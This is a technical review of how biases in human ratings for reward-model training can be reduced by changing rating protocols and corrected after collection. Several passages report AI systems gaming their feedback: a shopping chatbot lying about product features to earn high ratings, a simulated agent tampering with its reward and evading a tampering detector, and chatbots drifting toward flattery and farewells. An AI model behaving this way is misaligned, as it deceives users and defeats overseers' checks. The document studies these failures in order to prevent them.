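A policy can exploit a bias in ratings through learned habit or deliberate strategy, so developers have good reason to remove the bias before training starts. They can try to do this by changing the rating protocol, which covers what raters see, which questions they answer, when they answer them, and in what format. Researchers have tested few of these choices on people who rate chatbot answers, so much of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, simulations or AI judges.

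### Scores, pairs and best-worst choices

With either a slider or a seven-point scale, raters score one answer at a time. The slider can record smaller differences, but with either format some raters are stricter than others, and a single rater can grow stricter over time. Pairwise comparison largely avoids this problem but takes more work, since covering every pair of five answers to a prompt takes ten comparisons, while rating them individually takes five scores.

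Scoring answers one at a time often gives a different verdict from comparing them side by side, which suggests that the two formats don't measure the same thing. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* with 500 pairs of chatbot answers. Thirteen crowd workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose the better answer in each pair or called them equal. The researchers combined several workers' judgements of each item, and the two formats agreed on only 40.6% of pairs.

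| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: first answer | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: second answer | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

In most of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Even that may overstate the effect of format, because people also disagree when they use the same one. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's pairwise choice with the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between the two formats when scored the same way. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since combined judgements should be steadier than one worker's choice, but much of the apparent conflict between formats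 could be disagreement between people. A better test would have the same people judge the same answers in both formats, some weeks apart.

The study also doesn't show which format is less biased. In one example, workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them separately marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. The paper's summary describes the opposite case. Neither format favoured longer answers, since preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. However, answers this short leave little room for padding.

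The rating format can, however, change how much a model appears to improve. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a fixed reference model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the reward model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on scores. Developers who test a model in the same format they trained it on may therefore overestimate its improvement.

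Comparing answers may also draw attention to superficial differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had language models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or ingratiating without changing its facts. The rewriting reversed about 35% of verdicts when the models compared the answers directly, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

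This is partly because the judges rarely declared a tie when comparing answers. When two answers followed the instructions equally well and differed only in style, judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called them equal in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. A judge who has to pick a winner between equally good answers has little to base the choice on except style. The scores were still informative, because judges who gave scores could usually recognise an answer that broke the instructions, even when it sounded assertive.

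All the judges in this study were language models, and people may behave differently. Bansal and colleagues' workers called 31% of pairs equal, so they seem less reluctant than the models to declare a tie, although their pairs weren't matched for quality. Rewriting can also make an answer clearer, so the experiment needs a neutral rewording for comparison. Until someone repeats the experiment with people, it is a weak reason to switch human raters from comparisons to scores.

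Best-worst scaling is a compromise between rating items singly and comparing every pair. Raters see four items and choose the best and the worst. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that this is efficient because, if A is best and D is worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters chose it as best minus the share in which they chose it as worst. An item chosen as best in 40% of its appearances and as worst in 10% scores 0.3.

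Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared this method with a nine-point scale. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 words and short phrases were, giving the same number of responses under each method. The researchers then split each method's responses at random into two halves and ranked the terms separately in each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for the scale. The gap was far wider for hard items, such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17.

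Best-worst scaling matched the scale's 0.95 with three responses per term instead of ten. This saving may disappear with chatbot answers, because each best-worst response requires reading four items instead of one, for a total of twelve readings per term compared with the scale's ten. Reading a word takes almost no time, but reading the answers may be most of a chatbot rater's work. The method is also unsuitable for moment-by-moment ratings, since nobody can follow four agents at once.

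Better repeatability also doesn't remove a bias that raters share.

### Standardised scores and planted items

Researchers who evaluate machine translation deal with strict and lenient raters through a method called direct assessment. A rater reads a system's translation alongside one by a human and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well the system conveys the same meaning. The researchers then standardise each rater's scores:

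$$z = \frac{x - \text{rater's average}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

Standardising subtracts each rater's mean from their scores and divides by their standard deviation, which corrects for raters using the scale differently. If one rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, an 85 from the first and a 70 from the second both become +1. This is easy to do, but it works only if researchers assign items to raters at random. If the first rater received better translations, standardising would erase a real difference. It also doesn't remove bias that raters share. If everyone adds ten points for elegant wording, elegant translations will still score too high.

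Direct assessment also includes a check that raters are paying attention. Researchers add degraded copies of some translations, with part of the text replaced by unrelated words, and discard the ratings of anyone who doesn't reliably score these copies lower than the originals.

Audio engineers plant good items as well as bad ones. In MUSHRA, a common listening test, listeners rate several versions of a recording against the original. One version, called the hidden reference, is the original without a label. Another is deliberately poor, usually with the high frequencies removed. The engineers exclude ratings from listeners who often mark down the hidden reference, because those listeners either can't hear the differences or aren't paying attention.

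Chatbot developers could adapt both checks to measure bias as well as attention. They could plant two altered copies of a good answer among those being rated. One would contain a serious factual error but keep the same length, layout and tone, while the other would be correct but plainly formatted. A rater who takes more points off the plain copy than the false one is rewarding presentation over accuracy. However, someone has to write convincing errors, and raters who learn to spot planted errors may still miss others. A hidden reference also requires an answer that is known to be good, which is easy to find for arithmetic but not for advice about a marriage.

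Many developers look for agreement between annotators instead. At Meta, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of chatbot responses, then trained one reward model only on unanimous pairs and another on a randomly chosen label for every pair. The first model did no better than the second. Both predicted about 71% of the choices in a test set of unanimous pairs, up from 67% before training. On a test set with one random label per pair, the first model's accuracy stayed at 59% and the second's rose by one point. Extra annotators were therefore more useful for testing the reward model than for training it, at least for a subjective quality like engagement.

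### What raters see and what they answer

Other people's ratings are the easiest influence to remove. A rigged graph of audience approval changed viewers' verdicts on an election debate, so raters shouldn't see an average, a vote count or a colleague's score until they have submitted their own. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't remove biases the raters already share.

Showing the two answers in random order is just as easy. Raters may still favour the second answer, but each answer comes second about half the time, so the advantage averages out. Bansal and colleagues asked their AI judge about every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. Human raters would have twice as much work if asked to do this, and they might remember their first choice.

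Conversations need an extra precaution, because each response affects what comes next. When Nie and colleagues compare two versions of their chatbot, annotators judge a response from each version at every turn. The software then picks one of the two responses at random to continue the conversation, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. Otherwise the conversation could gradually come to suit one version's style.

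Plain rendering means removing bold type, headings and emoji before raters see an answer. Raters can't reward formatting they can't see, so this should work well against formatting bias in particular. But they also lose layout that makes an answer easier to use, and the chatbot can no longer learn from their ratings when a list would help. The developer also has to strip the formatting from any answers the reward model scores later. Otherwise the reward model will score formatting that raters never judged. The arena experiment that Zilinskas and colleagues recommend would test plain rendering.

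A gentler option is to keep the formatting but compare only answers that are similar in form. Nie and colleagues discard pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emoji, so that their preference model doesn't mistake these features for quality. To see what matching can achieve, suppose a reward model scores each answer as quality $q$ plus $b$ times its length $\ell$. The difference between two answers is then

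$$r_A - r_B = (q_A - q_B) + b\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, so the comparison contains no information about $b$. Matching therefore keeps the raters' preference for length out of the data. But if the reward model already scored long answers higher before this training, matched pairs don't correct that, and they can't train it to penalise padding.

Matching also wastes data, and each additional feature to match leaves fewer usable pairs. Nie and colleagues don't report a separate test of their filter. The share of their chatbot's responses that contained emoji more than tripled between the first version and the fifteenth, so filtering pairs wasn't enough to keep emoji use steady. The filter may still have worked, because the chatbot might have picked up emoji from conversations or other training data.

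Separate questions about accuracy and tone are meant to stop a pleasant style from raising the whole score. If an answer gets 9 out of 10 for tone and 3 for accuracy, a developer can give accuracy more weight, which is impossible with a single overall score of 6. But raters may let their general impression influence every answer, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect, and a separate question about accuracy won't help raters who can't tell whether a claim is true. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found that separate questions improved GPT-4's judgements, particularly of factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve those of crowd workers.

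Narrow questions about visible faults may work better. Nie and colleagues ask annotators whether a response wrongly refuses a request and whether it repeats a stock pattern. Annotators can answer both questions from the conversation, without specialist knowledge.

### More time and better evidence

Giving raters more time to avoid snap judgements doesn't help if they have no way to find mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people spent at least as long on the trained models' answers and still approved more of the wrong ones. A developer who pays for longer sessions should therefore also give raters a way to check answers, such as by looking up claims or running programs.

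Fact-checking aids can help raters work faster. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, people who read a language model's explanation of whether a claim was true were about as accurate as those who used a search engine, and quicker. But they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Showing them arguments for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, though it didn't make them significantly more accurate than people using search. An aid is especially risky if it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot being rated, because it will then confirm them.

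The best time to ask someone to rate practical advice is often after they have followed it, because they no longer have to guess how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this guessing makes immediate ratings easy to manipulate. If a shop's chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects to be happy with it and gives the chatbot a high rating.

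Waiting for real outcomes can take months, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played a customer who asked a chatbot about three products, bought one or none, and gave feedback either immediately or after learning how the purchase had turned out. The researchers then trained chatbots on this feedback. Satisfaction rose during training with both kinds of feedback, but the real value of customers' choices fell below zero with immediate feedback and rose with feedback given in hindsight.

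Liang and colleagues point out that the simulated outcome can be inaccurate and still remove the incentive to lie, provided the simulator doesn't see what the chatbot said. Suppose a satisfied customer gives 5, a disappointed one gives 1, and one who is truthfully told that no product is suitable gives 3. If the simulator wrongly predicts a good outcome 10% of the time, lying gets an average rating of 1.4, which is still below the 3 for honesty. However, the chatbot influences which product the customer buys, so if the simulated outcomes for one brand are too positive, training could still teach the chatbot to recommend that brand.

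The researchers tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talked to one chatbot. Participants could ask about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

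| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A choice had a value of −1 if the product failed the requirement and 0 if the participant bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the value was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

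The first two rows are good evidence for delaying ratings. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, but their later ratings differed by more than a point. The evidence for training on hindsight is less direct, because a language model provided the feedback used to train both chatbots. The test also favoured the method, because the requirement was explicit, the outcome was a plain fact, and participants learned it within minutes.

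Even in this simple setting, hindsight couldn't reveal when a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a suitable product, because people who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating. Personal advice is even harder to judge in hindsight, because its effects may stay hidden or may include a lasting change in the user's own standards.

### Rating an action that isn't carried out

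Delayed ratings rely on the system not having interfered with the rating process. Decoupled approval is a way to remove the incentive to interfere. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the policy chooses two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other. Training uses the rating only to make the rated action more or less likely.

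A hypothetical household robot can either tidy a room, which its owner values at 1, or press a button, which its owner values at 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. It currently does each half the time.

| | Tidying | Pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's true approval | 1 | 0 |
| Recorded rating when the owner rates what the robot did | 1 | 10 |
| Average recorded rating under decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |

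With ordinary ratings, the robot learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, it still presses the button half the time at first, but the extra 10 points are equally likely to go to either rated action. Each action's rating rises by 5 points on average, so tidying keeps its true 1-point advantage and the robot learns to tidy.

The general argument takes one line. Write $k$ for the rated action, $\delta(k)$ for the true approval, and $c$ for the amount that the other action adds to the rating. Policy-gradient training, a standard method, changes the policy in proportion to the rating times $\nabla\log\pi(k)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely. The average change is

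$$E\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = E\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + E[c]\;E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The last factor is always zero because making some actions more likely must make others less likely, so the interference has no effect on average. Separating $c$ from the rest is valid only because the policy chooses the two actions independently and $c$ doesn't depend on which action the supervisor rates.

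Uesato and colleagues tried this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could corrupt the feedback by moving a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, two algorithms | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
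| Decoupled approval, the same two algorithms | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |
| Reward the agent couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering, in one case to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably moved the blocks by accident. But most of the improvement over standard training came from switching to approval-based agents, even without decoupling. These agents pursued only the rating of the current action, so they had no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. Penalising the standard agent with a tampering detector failed, because the agent learned to evade the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes.

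A neural network already trained on the task, not a person, supplied all of these ratings. The experiment therefore avoided the method's main practical difficulty, which is that a supervisor has to predict the consequences of an action nobody carries out. The method also doesn't suit a dial or hovering pointer as normally used, because trainers react to what they see the agent do.

It would protect only partly against a chatbot that influences its raters. Suppose a compliment in one answer puts a user in a good mood, which adds a point to whatever they rate next. If they then rate a different answer, the compliment doesn't raise the score of the answer that contained it. But the user must read the second answer to rate it, so a compliment there can raise its score directly. The guarantee also fails if the influence raises ratings for some answers more than others. Once a chatbot has convinced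 Bob of a conspiracy theory, he will rate other conspiracy theories more highly, but not necessarily a weather forecast. Asking someone who never saw the conversation to rate the answer would deal with this problem better, although that person can still have their own biases.

### Repeated items, breaks and rotation

Showing raters some items twice shows how consistent their ratings are. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had people re-rate 180 words and phrases after intervals from a few minutes to a few days. People changed their rating 37% of the time, and those changes averaged 1.27 points on the nine-point scale. Changes became more common as the interval grew. Repeats take only the time needed to rate the items again, but raters may remember a striking answer and copy their earlier score.

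Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest choosing raters for their consistency. They gave ten people a 20-question reasoning test, then had them judge in two rounds whether GPT-4's answers to similar questions were correct. People with high reasoning scores gave the same judgement both times in 92% of cases, while those with low scores did so in 45%.

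Those figures can't support a hiring policy. The paper doesn't give the size of each group or the time between rounds, and it describes all the participants as graduates in one place but later contrasts legal experts with the general population. The lower figure, 45%, is odd, since someone who chose between "correct" and "incorrect" by tossing a coin would repeat the same judgement about half the time. It suggests either guesswork or some change between the rounds. Even if the gap is real, a test of reasoning puzzles may be a poor way to choose people to judge a message of condolence.

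A high test-retest score also doesn't rule out bias, since a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Repeats are more informative when the second copy differs in form, such as by removing bold type, because a change in the rating then reflects presentation as well as chance. Exact repeats show how much of the change is due to chance.

To reduce fatigue and strain, developers can limit how long people rate without a break and rotate them between disturbing and neutral material so that nobody spends weeks on the worst of it. These measures slow the work and require more trained staff. They may be worthwhile for the raters' wellbeing alone, but their effect on bias is uncertain.

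To help set the limit on shift length, a developer could show the same answers to some raters early in a shift and to others late, choosing at random who sees them when. If the late ratings are noisier or more biased towards long answers, the shift is too long. Randomising the order of all the other items would also stop the ratings people give when tired from falling mainly on one type of question or one version of the chatbot.

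The table ranks the options by the strength of the evidence from people, not by how useful they may turn out to be.

| Option | Evidence from people | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Hide other people's ratings | Randomised experiments in which false group reactions changed viewers' verdicts | Biases raters already share |
| Ask for ratings after the outcome | Liang and colleagues' study of 200 people, in which later ratings separated two chatbots that immediate ratings didn't | Outcomes that stay hidden, and lasting changes in the rater |
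| Provide fact-checking aids | An experiment in which aids saved time but misled people when wrong | Questions of taste, and errors the aid shares with the chatbot |
| Use best-worst choices | Kiritchenko and Mohammad's large comparison, which tested repeatability on words and phrases, not bias | Any shared bias |
| Standardise scores and plant known items | Established practice in translation and audio testing, not tested here on chatbot answers | Shared bias, and errors unlike the planted ones |
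| Randomise the order | A slight preference for the second answer among annotators, which random order cancels by design | Everything except position |
| Repeat items and screen raters | Many changed ratings on repeated words, and Alsagheer and colleagues' study of ten people | Consistent bias |
| Ask separate questions | One test with crowd workers, which found no significant improvement | Errors raters can't detect |
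| Match pairs or strip formatting | Nie and colleagues use matching but report no separate test of it | Features that nobody matched or removed |
| Replace comparisons with scores | Disagreement between formats, but no sign of which is less biased; Tripathi and colleagues tested only language models | Differences in strictness, and drift |
| Allow more time, limit sessions and rotate raters | Only indirect evidence | Errors raters can't detect, and shared bias |
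| Decouple the rated action | None, since Uesato and colleagues simulated the approval | The appeal of the rated answer itself |

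## What can be corrected after the ratings are collected?

Developers often have to work with existing ratings, including their biases, but they can still change how a reward model learns from those ratings and how much the model influences the policy. Errors that vary over time or between raters are the easiest to remove, because comparing or averaging ratings can cancel them. A bias that every rater applies consistently looks the same as quality in the data, so developers can correct it only if they already know what it is.

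### Comparing ratings from the same few seconds

Ji and Chen designed Pref-GUIDE to train a better reward model from the GUIDE recordings. It takes ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, and compares each rated clip with every other, making 45 pairs. The clip with the higher rating counts as preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the range, or 0.1 on GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1, the pair counts as a tie. The software then moves forward by one rating and repeats the process.

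For example, suppose the four clips in a window, A, B, C and D, were rated 0.10, 0.16, 0.40 and 0.35. A and B tie, C and D tie, and C and D each beat both A and B. If the trainer had been stricter and rated every clip 0.3 lower, all six pairwise results would be the same.

The reward model learns from these results with the Bradley-Terry formula. For a tie, the loss is the average of two losses, one for a win by each clip. This average is lowest, at 0.69, when the clips' scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1, so training on ties moves the two scores closer together.

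Pairing also produces more data from the same ratings. At two ratings a second, ten minutes of feedback gives 1,200 ratings but nearly 11,000 different pairs. However, these pairs aren't independent, and one accidental rating can affect 18 of them.

To see which errors cancel, write $q$ for how good a clip is, $s$ for how much of some appealing feature it has, $b$ for how much the trainer rewards that feature, and $c$ for the trainer's leniency at the time. The difference between two ratings is then

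$$f_i - f_j = (q_i - q_j) + b\,(s_i - s_j) + (c_i - c_j) + \text{noise}$$

A trainer's leniency hardly changes within a five-second window, so it nearly cancels when two clips from the same window are compared. If ratings for the same behaviour fall by 0.5 over ten minutes, they fall by only about 0.004 in one window, far less than the margin for a tie. The bonus for the appealing feature doesn't cancel, because one clip can have more of that feature than the other. For example, a trainer who likes fast movement for its own sake will favour the faster clip in every window.

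Local comparison has other limits. If the software assumes the wrong reaction delay, it will still attach ratings to the wrong clips. If the agent spends five seconds stuck in a corner, the pairs record only which clip was least bad.

### Letting 50 reward models vote

Pref-GUIDE has an individual version, which trains a reward model on one trainer's pairs, and a voting version, which combines the reward models of all 50 trainers. In the voting version, each trainer's model compares the two clips in every pair, and a tie counts as half a vote for each clip. If 35 models rate clip A higher, 10 rate the clips as tied and 5 rate clip B higher, A gets a label of 0.8. A final reward model then learns from these labels.

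Ji and Chen tested both versions on bowling, the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. After the human trainers stopped, they continued training with the reward model for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in the other games. The individual version beat GUIDE's regression in all three games with the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, but fell slightly below it in the treasure hunt with all 50 trainers. Voting gave the best results with both groups. In the two maze games, it also beat an expert-written reward based on distances and the area explored.

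Ji and Chen blame the treasure-hunt result on noisy trainers. Pairing may make such noise worse, since a difference of 0.11 produces the same label as a difference of 1.5. Ji and Chen also found that removing either the five-second window or the margin for ties made agents do worse.

The comparison between voting and the individual version isn't quite fair, because voting draws on 50 people's ratings instead of one person's. In the maze games, that is more than eight hours of human feedback per game. Ji and Chen therefore also trained one reward model on everyone's pooled pairs. Pooling did better than voting in bowling but worse in both maze games, so how the ratings are combined seems to matter in harder tasks.

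Why voting helps is less clear. Ji and Chen suggest that it dilutes the noise from less consistent trainers. But the 15 trainers with the lowest test scores (30% of the group) supplied 29% to 30% of the winning votes in each game. Their reward models matched the consensus almost as often as the other trainers' models did, so the test scores may be a poor guide to whose ratings are noisy.

Voting removes biases that differ between trainers. If half the trainers like fast movement and half dislike it equally, their votes cancel. A bias that all the trainers share survives the vote and may get stronger. Suppose every trainer picks the faster of two equally good clips 60% of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would learn a 60% preference. But if each of the 50 models scores the faster clip higher by more than the margin for a tie, the vote is unanimous, and the final model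 learns that the faster clip always wins.

### Marking progress and mistakes

An older method asks people to mark changes instead of using a steady rating scale. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained an agent in a simulated playhouse to follow spoken-style instructions, such as putting a tissue roll in the bath. Annotators watched recordings of five-minute sessions and marked moments when the agent made progress or a mistake, about 14 times per session. DeepMind collected 5.1 million marks in total.

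The team wanted to use comparisons, but two open-ended sessions with different tasks are hard to compare, so they compared moments within one session. The reward model gives each moment a score called its utility. If only positive marks are between two moments, the later moment should have the higher utility, and if only negative marks are, the earlier one should. The software skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them.

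Suppose the agent picks up the roll after 10 seconds and drops it after 20. The moment at 15 seconds should then rank above those at 5 and 25 seconds, but the software doesn't compare 5 with 25. It also learns nothing from a stretch without marks, whereas Meta's heart model treated every missing heart as a negative.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$$

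Over a session, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one. An agent that keeps dropping the roll and picking it up again therefore gains nothing, as long as the utility returns to the same level each time. It may not, because the model calculates utility from the whole session so far, not just the current scene. Using raw ratings as rewards would not prevent the agent from gaining through such loops.

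Abramson and colleagues then had people give the trained agent live instructions and judge whether it succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the rate for people in the same role and significantly more often than an agent trained only to imitate people. Gains were larger for movement than for answering questions. In preliminary experiments, a model trained to predict the marks directly did worse than one trained on comparisons between moments.

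The main weakness is that annotators mark what looks like progress at the time. If an agent has to empty a box onto the floor to find a toy, annotators may mark this as a mistake, and the agent may learn to avoid it. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce such short-sighted agents. Judging longer stretches of behaviour would help, but would give the agent less frequent feedback.

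### Learning from rating classes

Some methods have people sort clips into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets the boundaries between classes to match how often the rater used each one. If a rater calls 20% of clips bad, the lowest fifth of the reward model's scores count as bad. This adjusts for strict and lenient raters, but training also pulls every clip's score towards the middle of its class, even though some "good" clips may be much better than others.

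R4, which Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) introduced in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, needs no boundaries. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by their predicted total reward, and compares the ranks with the classes:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\text{rank}_i - \text{class}_i\big)^2$$

Suppose three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The errors are 1, 0 and 1, so the loss is 2/3. R4 uses a smooth version of the ranks so that the scores can be adjusted by gradient descent. The loss doesn't require the score gap between "bad" and "neutral" to equal the gap between "neutral" and "good", or all good clips to score the same.

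Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that rank every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower one. The proof assumes that raters make no errors. If a rater grows stricter over time, a clip rated "neutral" early on may be worse than one rated "bad" later, and a reward function that fits the ratings will then rank the two in the wrong order.

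R4 partly addresses changing standards by letting the classes change during training. Early on, it uses several classes to separate poor attempts. As the agent improves, R4 merges these classes into one "low quality" class and adds new ones at the top. However, merging classes doesn't correct a clip that the rater put in the wrong class.

With simulated ratings, R4 matched or beat earlier methods on six movement tasks, and its final results were significantly better on four. Kharyal and colleagues also ran a study in which eight people each rated 100 clips for one or both of two tasks. Participants used 4 to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to clips that scored similarly under the task's own reward. R4 still learned faster and reached better results than White and colleagues' method on both tasks.

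Those participants rated a fixed set of clips, so the study didn't test how well R4 works when raters watch an agent improve and start to expect more of it. Pref-GUIDE is better suited to that problem because it never compares ratings given minutes apart. If all raters prefer attractive movement, neither method removes that preference.

### Correcting for length and other known cues

If developers know that raters favour a particular cue, they can try to subtract its effect. Length-controlled scoring does this for length, and style control does something similar on chatbot leaderboards. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 for every 100 words. If a 600-word answer scores 2.0 and a 300-word answer scores 1.8, subtracting the length bonus leaves 1.4 and 1.5, so the shorter answer scores higher.

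It is hard to decide how much of the effect of length to subtract from the ratings. If 100 extra words raise a rating by 0.06 on average because they add useful detail, and by another 0.04 because raters are biased toward longer answers, ordinary ratings will show only the combined effect of 0.10. Subtracting all of it removes the credit for useful detail along with the bias. To isolate the bias, researchers would need ratings of the same content with and without padding.

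Another approach splits the reward model in two. One part predicts the share of the rating associated with length, the other predicts the rest, and training penalises any correlation between the second part and length. Developers then discard the first part and train the policy on the second. But if better answers tend to be longer, a perfect measure of quality would correlate with length, so the penalty would make the second part less accurate.

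Even a perfect correction for length leaves other cues for the policy to exploit. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus bonuses for length and for warmth. All three are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Choosing the best of 16 answers has these average effects, each in standard deviations of the trait itself:

| | Quality | Length | Warmth |
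|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +1.44 | +0.72 | +0.72 |
| Length bonus removed | +1.58 | 0 | +0.79 |

Removing the length bonus improves quality but also makes the chosen answers warmer, because warmth then accounts for more of the difference between scores. The correction is worthwhile here as long as the extra warmth does no serious harm. It would do more harm than good if it instead favoured answers that agree with false beliefs.

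In Meta's similar experiment with hearts, Han and colleagues made sure before training that their heart model's scores had little correlation with length, yet the chatbot still became more cheerful and more likely to say goodbye. Controlling length therefore doesn't prevent gaming through other cues. Because every version used the same heart model, we can't tell from this experiment whether the correction pushed the chatbot towards those cues. To find out, researchers could train one policy with the length correction and one without, stop both at the same distance from the starting model, and compare their tone, layout and agreement with users.

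Correcting the reward for a cue may not be enough to reduce the chatbot's use of it. Emoji use rose at Meta after Nie and colleagues hid emoji from the reward model, apparently because the chatbot copied earlier turns in the conversation. The team now also cleans the conversations used in training. Removing repetitive phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from fine-tuning data and training prompts cut their use in live conversations by 60%.

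They also track features such as length, layout and emoji at each stage of training, and check whether the answers that annotators or reward models prefer contain more of them. This can reveal that a feature is influencing preferences before the model learns to overuse it, but only if someone has thought to measure that feature.

A similar problem arises in choosing prompts for further training. Nie and colleagues found that selecting prompts with the lowest average reward picked four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because the reward model scored answers lower in longer conversations. They now select prompts whose answers vary most in score. Lowering every answer's score equally doesn't change how much the scores vary, just as a trainer's strictness cancels out within one of Pref-GUIDE's windows.

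### Limiting how much the ratings count

When developers can't remove a bias, they can give the ratings less influence. Meta's two teams tried or proposed several ways to do so.

| Limit | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|
| Give hearts a low weight | Han and colleagues compared weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on live users |
| Count hearts only if the answer is helpful enough | Han and colleagues proposed it but didn't test it |
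| Cap the win rate according to the reward model | Nie and colleagues adopted it after a failed version, without a controlled comparison |
| Use predicted hearts to check new models before release | Han and colleagues checked the predictions against ten past models |
| Use predicted reactions only to select training data | Nie and colleagues use it in their product but report no separate test |

Cutting the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the loss in the helpfulness score by nearly three-quarters, but it reduced the number of extra responses containing "bye" by only about two-fifths. It also reduced the number of extra hearts by about two-thirds, although that figure is uncertain. A lower weight therefore limits the damage, but it doesn't make the reward any better at distinguishing good answers from farewells.

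The helpfulness reward did little to prevent unnecessary farewells because Han and colleagues used each reward on its own set of prompts. When the heart model scored a reply to a greeting, the helpfulness model didn't score it, so nothing directly penalised a farewell in that reply. Training on both rewards could still push the chatbot towards helpfulness overall.

The proposed constraint would score each answer on both its chance of receiving a heart and its helpfulness. Suppose a chatbot writes three replies to a greeting. A farewell has a 0.4% chance of a heart and a helpfulness score of 0.5, a warm reply has 0.3% and 1.3, and a plain question has 0.2% and 1.5. The farewell would be chosen on hearts alone, but a minimum helpfulness score of 1.0 rules it out. The warm reply is then chosen because it is more likely than the question to receive a heart. When a user really is leaving, the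 helpfulness model should score a farewell high enough to meet the minimum.

Setting the minimum could be difficult because Bradley-Terry scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. A minimum of 1.0 might be strict for one question and lenient for another. Developers could instead require each answer to score at least as well as the original model's answer to the same prompt. Either way, the constraint can't prevent flattery that the helpfulness model also scores highly.

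After version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues decided to avoid overfitting by keeping each new version's win rate over the previous one, as measured by the reward model, below 65% and ideally at about 60%. One failure is weak evidence for an exact limit. They also watch for a large gap between win rates on user and internal prompts, which may be a better warning sign than either rate alone.

A ceiling like this limits the gain at each step but not the total gain across steps. If gains add up as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, and eight successive versions each beat the previous one 60% of the time, the last would beat the starting model about 96% of the time. The method therefore depends on collecting fresh ratings between steps. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models agreed with annotators on 61.9% of comparisons in a later batch of data, and its successor, whose training data included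 that batch, agreed on 74.2%. For ratings given during live chats, the figures were 54.6% and 66.9%. Fresh ratings help the reward model keep up with the policy, but if annotators always prefer slightly more flattery, flattery can build up even while every version stays under the ceiling.

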